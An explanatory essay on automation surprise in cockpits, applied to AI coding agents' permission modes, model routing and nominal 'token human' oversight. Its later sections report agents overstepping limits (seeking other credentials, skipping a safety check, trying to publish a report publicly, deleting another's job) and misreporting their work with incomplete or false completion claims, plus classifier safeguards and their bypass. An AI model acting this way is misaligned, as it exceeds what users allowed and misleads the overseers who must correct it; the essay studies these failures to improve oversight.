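*Models of Automation Surprise* (De Boer and Dekker, 2017) used answers from the same survey to compare two explanations. The psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey proposed the first in 2010. In their account, people who work with reliable automation come to trust it too much, become complacent, pay less attention, and lose track of what is going on. The second comes from a 2016 paper by Amy Rankin, Rogier Woltjer and Joris Field. They argue that pilots interpret what they see through their current understanding of the situation, and may overlook or explain away details that do not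 fit. When the mismatch grows too large, pilots are surprised and have to find a new interpretation.

De Boer and Dekker derived three predictions from the overtrust account: a surprise should sharply reduce a pilot's trust in the automation, an alarm or a colleague should usually reveal the problem, and pilots should name too much trust or poor awareness as the cause. The pilots' answers contradicted the first two. Of 180 pilots who described a surprise, 106 said their trust had not changed, and only 17 rated their loss of trust in the upper half of the scale. Of the 176 who said how they had discovered the surprise, 89 per cent had noticed it themselves, while an alerting system had warned 7 per cent and a colleague had told 5 per cent.

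Neither result is decisive. De Boer and Dekker asked pilots about the last time they exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?", and a pilot who exclaims this has usually noticed the problem already. Pilots could not report surprises they never noticed. This may be why air traffic controllers discovered none of the Dutch surprises, although they often spotted the problem first in the US incident reports that Trippe and Mauro analysed. A pilot who still trusts the system after a surprise may have learned something about a system that deserves trust, or may trust it too firmly. De Boer and Dekker acknowledge that self-reports of trust are unreliable, and that pilots might prefer to remember having solved a problem themselves.

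The answers about causes are even harder to interpret. Pilots could name several causes, and they named a system malfunction in 63 per cent of the surprises. De Boer and Dekker inferred that the pilots had misunderstood the system, because certified aircraft equipment seldom breaks down. That is plausible, but the pilots did not say so, and the inference counts their most common answer as support for the explanation De Boer and Dekker preferred.

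De Boer and Dekker also calculate their percentages from different totals. They report that pilots named too much trust in 38 cases, or 12 per cent, and consider this low compared with the 19 per cent who named a lack of knowledge about the aircraft's systems. But 38 is 12 per cent of the 315 reasons given, and 21 per cent of the 180 surprises. The 63 per cent for malfunctions must be a share of surprises, because 63 per cent of 315 would be 198, more than the number of surprises. If the 19 per cent is also a share of surprises, pilots blamed too much trust slightly more often than a lack of knowledge.

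On a separate question, pilots rated how often each factor contributes to surprises in general. Lack of knowledge scored slightly higher than too much trust, at 3.1 against 2.9 on a six-point scale, and wrong manual input scored highest, at 3.4. The survey is therefore good evidence that surprises are common and usually harmless, but much weaker evidence about why they happen. The two explanations can also both apply to the same event, because a pilot who trusts the system may look at it less often and also misread what it shows.

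### Why a reliable system is hard to watch

A pilot cannot look at every instrument at once and has to sample them. It makes sense to look most often at whatever changes most, such as speed and altitude, and less often at a mode display that nearly always shows what the pilot expects. But the pilot then takes longer to notice when the display shows something unexpected. If a pilot looks at the mode display every 60 seconds and the mode changes at a random moment, the change goes unseen for 30 seconds on average. More generally, if the pilot looks every *T* seconds, the chance that the pilot looks within *w* seconds of a change is *w*/*T*, as long as *w* is no larger than *T*.

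At Bangalore, full thrust would have prevented the crash if the pilots had applied it within 25 seconds of the engines going to idle. A pilot who checked the mode once a minute would have had about a 42 per cent chance (25/60) of checking in that time, while one who checked every 25 seconds would have been certain to. But a check only helps if the pilot takes in what the display means. If half of all checks fail to register, the chance for the pilot who checks once a minute falls to about 21 per cent.

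Pilots can miss a wrong mode even while actively monitoring an approach. In an MIT experiment reported in *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness* (Johnson and Pritchett, 1995), airline pilots flew landing approaches in flight path angle mode while monitoring both a head-up display and the ordinary instruments. On one approach, an experimenter secretly triggered vertical speed mode instead, which made the aircraft descend too fast. Ten of the 12 pilots did not detect the high rate of descent before the aircraft had departed significantly from its path. They had little reason to suspect the wrong mode because they had commanded the correct one. In an ordinary mode error, the pilot also wrongly believes that the correct mode is active.

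Researchers from Boeing, NASA and the University of Illinois wanted to know whether monitoring fails because pilots scan their instruments badly or because they do not know what to expect from the system. They recorded the eye movements of ten captains and ten first officers in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. According to Mumaw, each pilot flew for an hour from San Francisco to Los Angeles, and the researchers falsified the mode display three times to see whether the pilots would notice.

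The recordings showed that pilots watched basic flight data, such as speed and altitude, far more than they watched the mode display. They often did not check that a mode they had selected was active, and they often missed changes that the system made by itself. In other cases they looked at the mode display but did not work out what it meant for the aircraft. Telling pilots to look at the display more often would not help with those cases. *Analysis of Pilot Monitoring Skills and a Review of Training Effectiveness* (Mumaw, Billman and Feary, 2020), a later NASA review, accordingly treats monitoring as making sense of the situation rather than moving the eyes in the right pattern.

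Airlines assign one of the two pilots to monitor the other's flying and catch what the other misses. If each pilot independently missed a hypothetical 30 per cent of mode changes, both would miss only 9 per cent. They would miss more if they tended to look away at the same time, and if their lapses coincided completely, they would miss 30 per cent, the same as one pilot. Jarvis (2017), in *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit*, tracked the eyes of 17 Boeing 737 crews and found signs of such overlap. When the pilots who were flying turned their attention from the main flight display to the navigation display, the monitoring pilots did so too. Jarvis suggests that accidents blamed on inadequate monitoring may instead result from this kind of parallel monitoring.

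Vigilance, the ability to stay alert for rare events, also declines with time. The half-hour limit that Bainbridge took from vigilance research is shorter than most airline flights. With about one surprise every 110 flights, a pilot may go months without seeing the automation do anything unexpected, so nearly every check of the mode display turns out to be unnecessary. More reliable automation makes checking seem even less worthwhile.

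After noticing that something is wrong, a pilot still faces the out-of-the-loop problem, in which people who have been watching an automatic system perform worse when they suddenly have to control it. Bainbridge argued that their skill and their feel for the system's current state may have faded, so they need time to catch up. In a simulator study by Nikolic and Sarter (2005), reported in *Beyond Automation Surprises*, pilots seldom diagnosed the problem because they knew too little about the system and had too little time. Weak feedback had already delayed their discovery of the problem and allowed it to grow. The pilots as a group still completed the flight successfully, which suggests that a crew can often recover an aircraft without knowing why it went off course.

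Surprise slows people down. Landman (2017) distinguishes it from startle, which is a physical reaction to something sudden or threatening, such as a loud bang. Surprise can develop slowly and without any alarm. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle, and surprise effects* describes an experiment by Casner and colleagues in which 18 pilots faced a stall, a low-level wind shear and an engine failure on takeoff. When the event came as a surprise, the pilots responded more slowly and followed the correct procedures less well. Although these were not automation surprises, the finding is relevant to simulator research in general, because volunteers in a simulator expect something to go wrong and may react faster than they would on a quiet flight.

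### How seldom surprises cause accidents

In 2013 the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group, which an FAA advisory committee and the Commercial Aviation Safety Team set up jointly, reported on how crews use modern flight systems. According to Avi-Go's *Automation Surprise*, an article on an aviation website, the group found that automation-related surprise contributed to 23 per cent of the accidents and 45 per cent of the safety incidents it reviewed.

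These figures describe flights that had already gone wrong, so they do not show how likely a surprise is to lead to an accident. The Dutch survey suggests that this is very unlikely. Surprises seem far more common in accidents than in ordinary flying, where a pilot encounters one about once every 110 flights. But part of the difference may arise because a failing engine or a sudden change of plan gives the crew and the automation more opportunities to behave unexpectedly, and because investigators look for surprises that would otherwise go unrecorded.

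Woods and Sarter acknowledge that new cockpit technology has brought safety benefits and the breakdowns they saw in simulators usually have no significant consequences in actual flights. They credit much of this to the skill of the people involved. Pilots warn each other about features that can surprise them, and airlines write rules against using certain functions in difficult situations. One training manager told Woods and Sarter that "the most important thing to learn is when to click it off."

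## Mode changes in AI assistants and agents

A coding agent told to delete old log files may delete them at once, ask for permission first, or refuse. Its response depends partly on its settings, much as an A320's response to a number on the control panel does. Five kinds of setting in current AI systems work as modes. The first is the permission setting, which determines which actions an agent may take without asking. The second is the model, since one product may use several models of different ability. The third is the set of available tools, which determines whether the system can, for example, search the web or read a particular folder. The fourth is the working context, which is the text the model uses to produce its next output. In a long conversation the software shortens this text, a step called compaction, and details can get lost. The fifth is the software version, which determines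 the defaults and often the rules.

The examples in the table come from Anthropic's documentation and concern the coding agent Claude Code and the model Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. A classifier here is a separate model that allows or blocks each request or action.

| Kind of mode | Trigger | Who starts the change | What the user sees | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
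| Permission setting | The user presses Shift+Tab | User | A new label in the status bar | Which actions run without asking |
| Permission setting | A classifier blocks three actions in a row | Software | A request for approval | The user decides instead of the classifier |
| Permission setting | An organisation disables auto mode | Administrator | A message that settings have disabled auto mode | The session leaves auto mode |
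| Answering model | A classifier flags a request, or a file the model has read | Software | A notice, and the model's name on the answer | A less capable model answers and stays selected |
| Available tools | The user refuses a file read and chooses to block such reads from now on | User | The refusal | File tools stop reading outside the project, in later sessions too |
| Working context | Compaction removes an old message | Software | The same permission label as before | A limit that the user typed may stop applying |
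| Software version | An update | Vendor, or whoever installs it | A notice, shown once | New sessions start in auto mode instead of asking |

Compaction comes closest to the indirect mode changes that surprised pilots. If a user types "don't push", meaning the agent should not upload code to the shared repository, the classifier blocks uploads it would otherwise allow. The classifier finds this limit by rereading the conversation before each decision, not by checking a stored rule, so the limit can disappear when compaction removes the message. The status bar still correctly shows auto mode, so a user who checks it won't see that the limit is gone. Anthropic advises anyone who needs a firm guarantee to write a deny rule, which blocks a type of action in every mode.

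### Claude Code's permission modes

Claude Code reads and edits a programmer's files and runs shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer's operating system. It has six permission modes, which Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* sets out by what runs without a prompt:

| Mode | What runs without asking the user |
|---|---|
| Manual | Reading files |
| Accept edits | Reading, editing project files, and common file commands |
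| Plan | Reading, and commands that the classifier approves; edits wait until the user accepts a plan |
| Auto | Almost everything that the classifier does not block |
| Don't ask | Only what the user approved in advance; the software refuses the rest |
| Bypass permissions | Almost everything, with no classifier |

Switching from manual to auto mode moves the user from being in the loop, approving actions, to being on the loop, supervising them. In auto mode, the software first applies any rules the user has written. It then approves reading and ordinary edits inside the project, and sends nearly everything else to the classifier. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually tries another way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the software asks the user to approve actions again.

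Users could easily miss the end of that pause, because auto mode resumes when they approve the action in the prompt. Approving that one command also returns the commands that follow to the classifier. A user who believed the agent had permanently returned to manual approval would expect to see the next command before it ran.

Some of the controls also make mode errors more likely. Shift+Tab normally switches to the next mode, so pressing it in plan mode leaves plan mode. But if the agent has just presented a plan and is waiting for an answer, Shift+Tab approves the plan, and the agent starts editing. In its documentation, Anthropic tells users to press Esc before Shift+Tab in this case.

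A label can also cover two different behaviours. Plan mode normally blocks edits until the user accepts a plan. If the user started a terminal session with bypass permissions available, the software does not enforce the block. The agent still has an instruction not to edit, but any edit it attempts goes through without a prompt. The label looks the same in both situations, as with the switches of Degani's cruise control, so a user who knows what plan mode is may still not know whether the software is enforcing the block.

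The default mode has also changed. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced auto mode as a preview that developers had to turn on. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on several paid plans would start in auto mode from 14 August, unless the user or an administrator had chosen otherwise. By late November, current versions of the program started ordinary interactive sessions in auto mode on every plan. After the change, a user who opened the program as usual got an agent that acted in situations where it would previously have asked first.

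Updates can also change what a mode does. According to Anthropic's earlier engineering article *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, repeated blocks end a run when there is no user to ask. In the November documentation, such a run continues without the blocked action. An update can thus make a user's accurate mental model wrong, which seldom happens to a pilot between two flights on the same aircraft.

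### Leaving auto mode to be careful

Users can write allow rules, which approve a type of command in advance. A narrow rule might cover only the command that runs a project's tests. A broad rule that covers every command starting with "python" comes close to approving everything, because a Python program can do almost anything on a computer, including deleting files and sending data elsewhere.

In manual mode, a command that matches an allow rule goes ahead, according to Anthropic's guide for developers. Anthropic's engineers saw that broad allow rules would defeat auto mode, because the most dangerous commands would never reach the classifier. The software therefore suspends these broad rules when a session enters auto mode and restores them when the user switches to another mode.

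Suppose a programmer wrote a broad rule months ago allowing Python commands, to avoid constant prompts, and has worked in auto mode since August. Today's task affects a live customer database. Anthropic recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when they make high-stakes changes to such systems, so the programmer presses Shift+Tab. The status bar shows manual mode. The agent then proposes a Python script that alters the database. The old rule matches, so the script runs without review by the programmer or the classifier.

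| Proposed action | Auto mode | Manual mode, no broad rule | Manual mode, broad Python rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an ordinary project file | Runs | User decides | User decides |
| Upload code to the shared repository | Classifier decides | User decides | User decides |
| Run a Python script | Classifier decides | User decides | Runs |

This sequence is inferred from the documented rules, not taken from a reported accident. A deny rule would stop the script, and a rule to always ask would bring up a prompt. A sandbox, which limits what a command can reach, might contain the damage. Claude Code also has a check against deleting important folders, but it covers two deletion commands and would not catch a Python script that deleted the same folders.

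The conditions for it are common, though. Anthropic found in June 2026 that 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written at least one allow rule for shell commands. It also reported that 5 per cent had rules allowing any command and another 43 per cent had broad rules like the Python one, but it is unclear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with rules. If they are shares of all users, nearly half of users had a rule broad enough to cause the problem. If they are shares of those with rules, about a quarter did.

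The programmer's mistake resembles the one at Bangalore because in both cases a reasonable input, made for one purpose, has a side effect that depends on something done earlier. Manual mode is the stricter mode for everyone who has no broad rules, but here the ranking is reversed. Even with prompts restored, switching to manual mode may protect less than the programmer expects, because in Anthropic's own study people approving prompts caught far fewer dangerous commands than the classifier did. However, in an earlier test on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions, the classifier let 17 per cent through, and Anthropic wrote that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checked every action.

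### When another model answers

In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 with a router that chose between a fast model and a slower one that reasons at length before answering. It told users in the launch announcement that the router based its choice on the type and difficulty of the conversation, the tools needed, and explicit requests to think hard. The next day the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the router had been out of service for part of launch day, which had made GPT-5 seem much less capable. He promised to make it clearer which model was answering. Users had known that the system switched models, but they had no easy way to tell whether a poor answer that day came from a failed router or a hard question.

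Anthropic's Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026, switched models for a different reason. Its classifiers check requests for risky subjects, such as hacking techniques and parts of biology. When a classifier flags a request in Anthropic's apps, a less capable Opus model answers instead. According to the model's technical report, the *System Card* (2026), the app shows the user which model handled the request. Programmers who connect to Fable 5 through their own software get a refusal with a reason, unless they have set up a fallback. Anthropic told Fortune (2026) at the launch that at least 95 per cent of sessions ran entirely on Fable 5.

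The current notice is good feedback by cockpit standards. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, a help page, explains that the user sees a message about the switch and that the answer is labeled with the name of the model that wrote it. The switch can still surprise users. The classifiers also check files, search results and stored memories, so text that the user never typed can cause a switch. The weaker model then stays selected for the rest of the conversation, so a user who missed the notice will also send it later, harmless questions. Switching back may not last, because the flagged request remains in the conversation and can trigger the classifier again.

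After Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards, Anthropic's improved classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding, as the company acknowledged in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Users can turn off automatic switching. The conversation then pauses when a classifier flags a request, and the user chooses whether to reword it or send it to a weaker model.

One safeguard was hidden at first. It applied to requests for help developing the most advanced language models, because Anthropic feared that such help would speed up competitors with weaker precautions. Fable 5 would still answer, but less effectively. Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, quoted Anthropic's original system card, which said that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user". Researchers objected, and the day after the launch Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it would make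 the safeguard visible and send flagged requests to Opus 4.8. It revised the system card on 11 June.

Anthropic had disclosed the hidden safeguard, but only in a technical report of more than 300 pages. Woods and Sarter's distinction between available and observable feedback fits this case. A researcher who had read the report would have known that such limits existed, but could not have told from a mediocre answer whether one had just taken effect.

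### Improvisation without a mode change

Other surprises involve no mode change. In a case inside Anthropic, Claude tried to upload a report to an internal drive. When the upload failed, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site, which its user had not asked for and would probably have refused. The auto mode classifier blocked the attempt, and the software asked the user what to do next. Anthropic's account mentions no change of permission mode, model or tools between the two attempts.

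A useful test is whether a supervisor who knew every setting could have predicted the action. The programmer could have, by remembering the Python rule and how leaving auto mode would affect it. The user with the failed upload could not have predicted that the agent would try to publish the report elsewhere, because no setting corresponds to doing that when a drive is unavailable. The permission mode determined only what happened once the agent tried. Manual mode would normally have shown the user a prompt, while bypass mode would probably have let the report become public. A better mode display would therefore help the programmer but do little for the other user.

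Anthropic calls this kind of action overeager. Its engineers describe an agent that hit a login error and began searching the computer for other credentials, and another that repeated a failed command with a flag that skipped the safety check. In a third case, a user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent looked through the jobs on a shared computing cluster, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The classifier is meant to block the deletion because the job might belong to someone else.

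The third case also fits a warning about literal-minded automation. *Wrong, Strong, and Silent* (Dekker and Woods, 2024) uses this term for a system that cannot tell whether its model of the world matches the real one. Such a system does what is right for the situation it assumes, even if the real situation is different. Deleting the job would be correct if the agent had guessed the owner correctly, and the idling engines at Bangalore were right for a different phase of flight. Dekker and Woods note that people have given this warning for over 70 years, and argue that the risk grows as organisations give automated systems more autonomy and authority. When such a system acts on a wrong assumption, someone has to recognise that the action does not fit the situation and step in.

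Agents are not always literal-minded in this sense. The agent with the failed upload detected that its first plan had not worked, and the trouble came from how freely it adapted. An agent can also ask when an instruction is unclear, which an autopilot cannot do. But auto mode, which gives the agent more authority, also encourages Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions.

### What agents report about their own actions

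The comparison with cockpits works well for permission modes. They are a limited set of states with written rules, so a designer could in principle search them for disagreements with a user's mental model, as Rushby did for autopilots. Such a search should find disagreements like the one in the sequence with the Python rule. The comparison works less well for the agent's behavior within those rules. Mitchell and colleagues point out that developers build agents to work flexibly without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list all their possible actions and failures in advance. An agent can also respond differently to the same instruction at different times, even in the same permission mode.

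An agent can describe its actions in ordinary sentences, which gives it one advantage over an autopilot that shows only a few letters on a display. A coding agent can write that the upload failed and that it intends to use a public site instead. If such descriptions were complete and accurate, they could make up for the missing list of modes.

Coding agents' reports of their own work are far from complete. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) analysed 5,851 real sessions in which developers used coding agents in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*. The agents took 355,942 actions, about 61 per session, and their reports referred to roughly one in eleven. A reader who had only the report could reconstruct about a fifth of the record of actions.

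Some omissions may not matter to a developer, such as which files the agent opened. But the reports covered about as much in sessions that later needed human correction as in those that did not, so a reader could not use the amount of detail as a warning. The study also compared each report with the plan the agent had stated at the start. The reports did not generally resemble the plan more than the work actually done, but they leaned more towards the plan as the work moved away from it. This is a problem for supervisors, who most need an accurate report when the agent has done something unplanned. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do.

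An agent's report can also be false. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes tests in which agents had to review files, some with planted defects. In 67.9 per cent of runs, the agent left at least one required file completely unread. Depending on the model, between 59 and 96 per cent of these incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, which either claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap. Runs with such false claims were also more likely to miss planted defects than runs in which the agent had opened every file. The researchers designed the tasks to reveal this behaviour, so the figures do not measure how often it occurs in everyday work. The tests show that an agent can report that it finished even when its context contains evidence of an omission.

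*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) collected cases from actual use. In one, a user complained that a program could not find its database tables. The agent reported that it had fixed the database setup step, but the code it had written discarded every instruction for creating the tables. The researchers started from cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted it was wrong or unsupported. This method finds clear examples but cannot show how common false claims are, because it misses those that nobody questioned. The agent's admission may also be wrong, because an agent may give in to a mistaken user.

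Newer models seem to do better on at least one measure. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a consultancy's review of the system card, gives Fable 5 a dishonesty rate of 4.6 per cent in Anthropic's test of code summaries, compared with 65.2 per cent for the older Sonnet 4.6. But the card also describes shortcomings in the underlying model. In one example, the model reported that a production release was healthy without checking enough, and in another it reported that it had tested work from end to end when it had not.

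Claude Code uses a classifier to decide which of the agent's actions to block. Its requests to the classifier include the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but leave out the agent's explanations, so that those explanations cannot lead the classifier to approve something dangerous. In Anthropic's tests, adding the agent's messages and the results of its actions made the classifier worse at recognising overeager behaviour. A developer who reads only the final report, by contrast, sees the agent's explanation but few of its actions.

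## What "token human" means and how to test for it

Critics use the informal phrase "token human" for someone who oversees a machine in name only. For example, a developer who approves an agent's work after reading only the agent's own report is formally its overseer, but the approval adds little if the report is incomplete or false. "Token" has the same sense here as in "token gesture" and does not refer to the pieces of text that language models process. The phrase has no clear originator and is not a legal or technical term, but regulators and researchers describe the same problem in other words.

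### Token gestures, rubber stamps and humanwashing

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions "based solely" on automated processing. European data protection authorities used the phrase "token gesture" in guidelines, adopted in February 2018, that explain which decisions this covers. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from the Spanish data protection agency (AEPD), quotes their warning that an organisation cannot avoid the restrictions by "fabricating human involvement". Their example was someone who routinely applies automatically generated profiles to people but has no influence on the result.

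Binns and Gallo wrote in *Automated Decision Making*, an article for the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), that the restrictions on automated decisions still apply when a human has merely "rubber-stamped" the decision. The UK has since written "meaningful human involvement", the opposite of token involvement, into its own law. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* still contrasts active involvement with a token gesture.

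Researchers and programmers have added their own labels. Wagner, in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, defines "quasi-automation" as including humans as a basic rubber stamp in an otherwise automatic system. Willison (2026) quotes software engineer Kyle Kingsbury's prediction that companies will employ "meat shields", people who are accountable for AI systems and can take the blame when something goes wrong. "Token human" is less precise than either term, and it can suggest that the reviewer is at fault, even though the reviewer often had no say in how the employer arranged the work.

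Companies and commentators "humanwash" an AI system when they use phrases such as "human in the loop" to make it look good and leave out uncomfortable facts about its downsides. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) uses the word in this sense and compares the practice to greenwashing, in which a company exaggerates how environmentally friendly it is. Business ethicists had earlier used the word for misleading the public about what humanlike machines can do.

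Wilson and colleagues think the loop metaphor makes this easier. Keeping a colleague in the loop means keeping them informed, usually without expecting them to act. An engineer's control loop, by contrast, sends instructions back to the machine it measures. A person supervising a remote robot can be part of such a loop, but a system that scores loan applications normally has no comparable path back to the sources of its information. A bank could therefore describe its staff as "in the loop" when they only receive the results.

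They recommend asking whether the person helps train the system or takes part in its decisions, what effect the person is supposed to have, and what evidence there is of it. If someone takes part in decisions without any evident effect, they consider the claim likely to be humanwashing. An organisation that has never measured the effect would fail this test even if its reviewers were excellent, so failing shows that the claim lacks support, not that it is false.

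### Five things an overseer needs

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) argues that people can intervene only if they understand when action is needed and have enough control to take it. It warns that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control by making people responsible for harm they can't prevent. It also discusses overseers' knowledge, motivation and available time. Together with the authority and competence that regulators demand, these points give five conditions: information, time, competence, authority and an incentive to object.

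An invented example shows why an overseer needs all of them. A bank's model rejects a loan application because it mistook the applicant's monthly income for annual income. A loan officer has to confirm each rejection before the bank sends it.

If the officer's screen shows only a score and a recommendation, the officer cannot see the mistake. The officer needs the original application, or some other information that does not come from the model. But more information is not always better. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a user who approves an agent's general plan cannot catch a mistake in the details of one command, while an operator who sees hundreds of commands may miss the one that matters.

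The officer also needs time to read the application. Hlophe's blog post on credit decisions in South Africa describes a reviewer with 847 applications to review by the end of the day. An eight-hour day without breaks would allow 34 seconds for each. An officer could compare two income figures shown side by side in that time, but could not read three months of bank statements.

Competence means knowing enough to recognise that the income is implausible, and being able to judge it independently of the model. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) describes an intensive-care clinician who has worked with a warning system for so long that it has reshaped their sense of which patients are in danger. The clinician can still override the system but may struggle to see dangers it was not built to detect. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) reports that in September 2026 a UK parliamentary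 committee asked for reviewers who are informed and independent enough to form a view that is not simply shaped by the system's output.

An officer who finds the mistake still needs the authority to change the decision and software that lets them do so. The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) considers it a mistake to assume that operators have the authority to decide and suitable ways to override the system. Crick adds that reviewers must be able to use their power in the time available.

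Finally, suppose that overriding the model requires a written explanation and counts against the officer if the borrower later defaults, while nobody reviews confirmed rejections. Even an officer with all the other advantages would do better to click "confirm". Tech Policy Press' *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop* describes research suggesting that people in highly automated jobs gradually become worse at detecting errors, especially when they expect to lose more than they gain by questioning the system.

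Small gaps in each condition add up. Suppose each of the five conditions holds for 80 per cent of the model's errors, independently of the others. All five then hold for only 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent, of the errors, so the officer would miss about two in three. If the gaps always affected the same errors, the officer could catch as many as 80 per cent.

### By design or through routine

Some reviewers are tokens from their first day, because the software gives them no way to reject a recommendation or their quota leaves no time to read it. The employer may intend this. *Humans in the Loop* (2023), a law review article by Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, lists ways the law encourages organisations to add a person. For example, doing so may bring them under looser rules or shield decisions from challenge.

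Well-meaning policymakers can also create token humans. In *Humans in the Loop*, a summary of the article, Clark describes a trap in which policymakers add a person to make up for an algorithm's weaknesses but neglect the interface, handovers and training that the person would need.

Other reviewers start with everything they need and gradually lose it. Hallsworth, in *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, imagines radiologists signing off most of the scans an AI system has read first, and compliance officers waving through most of the transactions a model has sorted. As with Bainbridge's operators, the reviewers' attention and skills fade, and people who feel they no longer control the outcome also feel less responsible for it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it, makes this worse. Managers can speed up the decline with decisions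 that seem sensible, such as raising the quota after a year in which careful review found few errors.

The two kinds of token human need different remedies. Training cannot help a reviewer who has no way to reject anything, and adding a reject button does little for one who has stopped reading. An organisation can tell which kind it has by checking how reviewers handle known errors over time. A reviewer who is a token by design misses them from the first week, while one who became a token through routine would have caught them at first and missed them a year later.

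An employer can sometimes foresee that review will become routine. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws on the experience of policing, argues that organisations want to save effort by automating analysis while keeping the safety of human judgement over it. But careful review takes the time, attention and expertise that the system was meant to free. An employer that budgets for the full savings but not for the cost of review has in effect chosen token review, even if its first reviewers are diligent.

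### A step in the decision or an overseer of it

Baum and Laux define an overseer as someone who has been systematically prepared to monitor a system and intervene when necessary, and is in a position to do so, in order to reduce the risks from AI substantially. They compare a person in the loop, who is a necessary step in the decision (for example, by having to approve it), to a gate, and a person on the loop, who can redirect a process that runs without them, to a switch. They argue that neither position amounts to oversight by itself.

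They also claim, more contentiously, that oversight always belongs to the role on the loop. A loan officer who must sign every decision is part of the process that produces decisions, and a signature shows only that the process ran. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) adopts the distinction and concludes that a gate people pass as a matter of routine provides no oversight.

Baum and Laux allow the same officer to produce a decision by signing it and oversee the model by checking its work. They can therefore accept the objection that an officer who reads every file and refuses the bad ones oversees the model far better than an inattentive supervisor watching a dashboard. Whether checking is a separate role is partly a matter of definition, but the two jobs conflict in practice. Decisions stop when the officer stops signing, so colleagues notice delays the same day but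 may not notice careless checking for years. Where only the officer can check individual decisions, Baum and Laux suggest that someone else should look for patterns across many of them.

A person who watches a system closely and rightly never overrides its decisions produces the same record as one who never looks. They differ only in what they would do if the system went wrong.

### A test by effect

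One way to find out whether review makes a difference is to compare the errors that remain after it with the errors the machine makes alone. Let *p* be the machine's error rate. The catch rate *c* is the share of its wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects, and the false override rate *f* is the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes. After review, the errors consist of those the reviewer missed, *p*(1 − *c*), and those the reviewer introduced, (1 − *p*)*f*. The error rate after review is therefore

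*p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)*f*

Without review the error rate would be *p*, so review reduces errors only if *pc* is greater than (1 − *p*)*f*. The table applies the formula to 10,000 decisions, with an error rate of 5 per cent, a false override rate of 1 per cent and two catch rates. All of these inputs are illustrative.

| | Catch rate 13.6% | Catch rate 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Machine errors | 500 | 500 |
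| Errors the reviewer corrects | 68 | 250 |
| Errors the reviewer misses | 432 | 250 |
| Correct decisions the reviewer wrongly changes | 95 | 95 |
| Errors after review | 527 (5.27%) | 345 (3.45%) |

The weaker reviewer makes the decisions slightly worse, because 95 new errors outweigh 68 corrections. To break even, the reviewer would have to catch 19 per cent of the machine's errors. If the machine's error rate falls to 1 per cent and the false override rate stays the same, the reviewer has to catch 99 per cent of the errors to break even, because there are now 99 correct decisions for every wrong one. Reviewers can do net harm in practice too. Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024) reports that adding a human made people more willing to use automated decision-making but made the decisions less accurate.

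The weaker reviewer is not strictly a token, because they change 163 decisions out of 10,000. A complete token would change none and leave the error rate at 5 per cent, which is lower than the 5.27 per cent with the weaker reviewer.

The formula counts every error equally, whereas Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by the severity of harm as well as its likelihood. If a missed machine error does harm *M* and a false override does harm *F*, review reduces the total harm when *pcM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*fF*. For the weaker reviewer, this happens once a missed error does about 1.4 times as much harm as a false override. An agent that deletes a customer database does far more harm than a user who wrongly refuses a harmless command and makes the agent try again. Even a poor reviewer may therefore be worth having when an agent could delete a database, depending on what the reviewer's time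 costs.

Organisations often know how many outputs a reviewer approves but not what share of the bad ones the reviewer catches. A high approval rate alone is not evidence that the reviewer is good or bad at catching them. If 100 of 10,000 outputs are bad, a perfect reviewer rejects those 100 and approves 99 per cent. A reviewer who rejects 100 outputs at random has the same approval rate but catches, on average, only one of the bad ones.

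An approval rate is easier to interpret when the machine's error rate is known. Suppose a reviewer approves all 847 decisions in a batch the size of Hlophe's. If the model is wrong 1 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that the batch contains no errors is about 1 in 5,000, so the reviewer has almost certainly missed at least one. If the model is wrong once in 10,000 decisions, that chance is about 92 per cent, and approving everything was probably right.

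To estimate the catch rate, someone has to identify the wrong outputs independently of the reviewer, for example by having a second person check a sample or by planting errors. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends measuring what people detect, how well they intervene, how long they take, their mental workload and whether the system recovers, none of which can be inferred from the presence of an approval button.

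### The case for keeping a weak reviewer

Correcting errors is only one reason to involve a person. Clark lists others from the nine roles that Crootof, Kaminski and Price identify, such as shutting a system down in an emergency or giving reasons for a decision. A reviewer who misses many errors might still do these jobs well.

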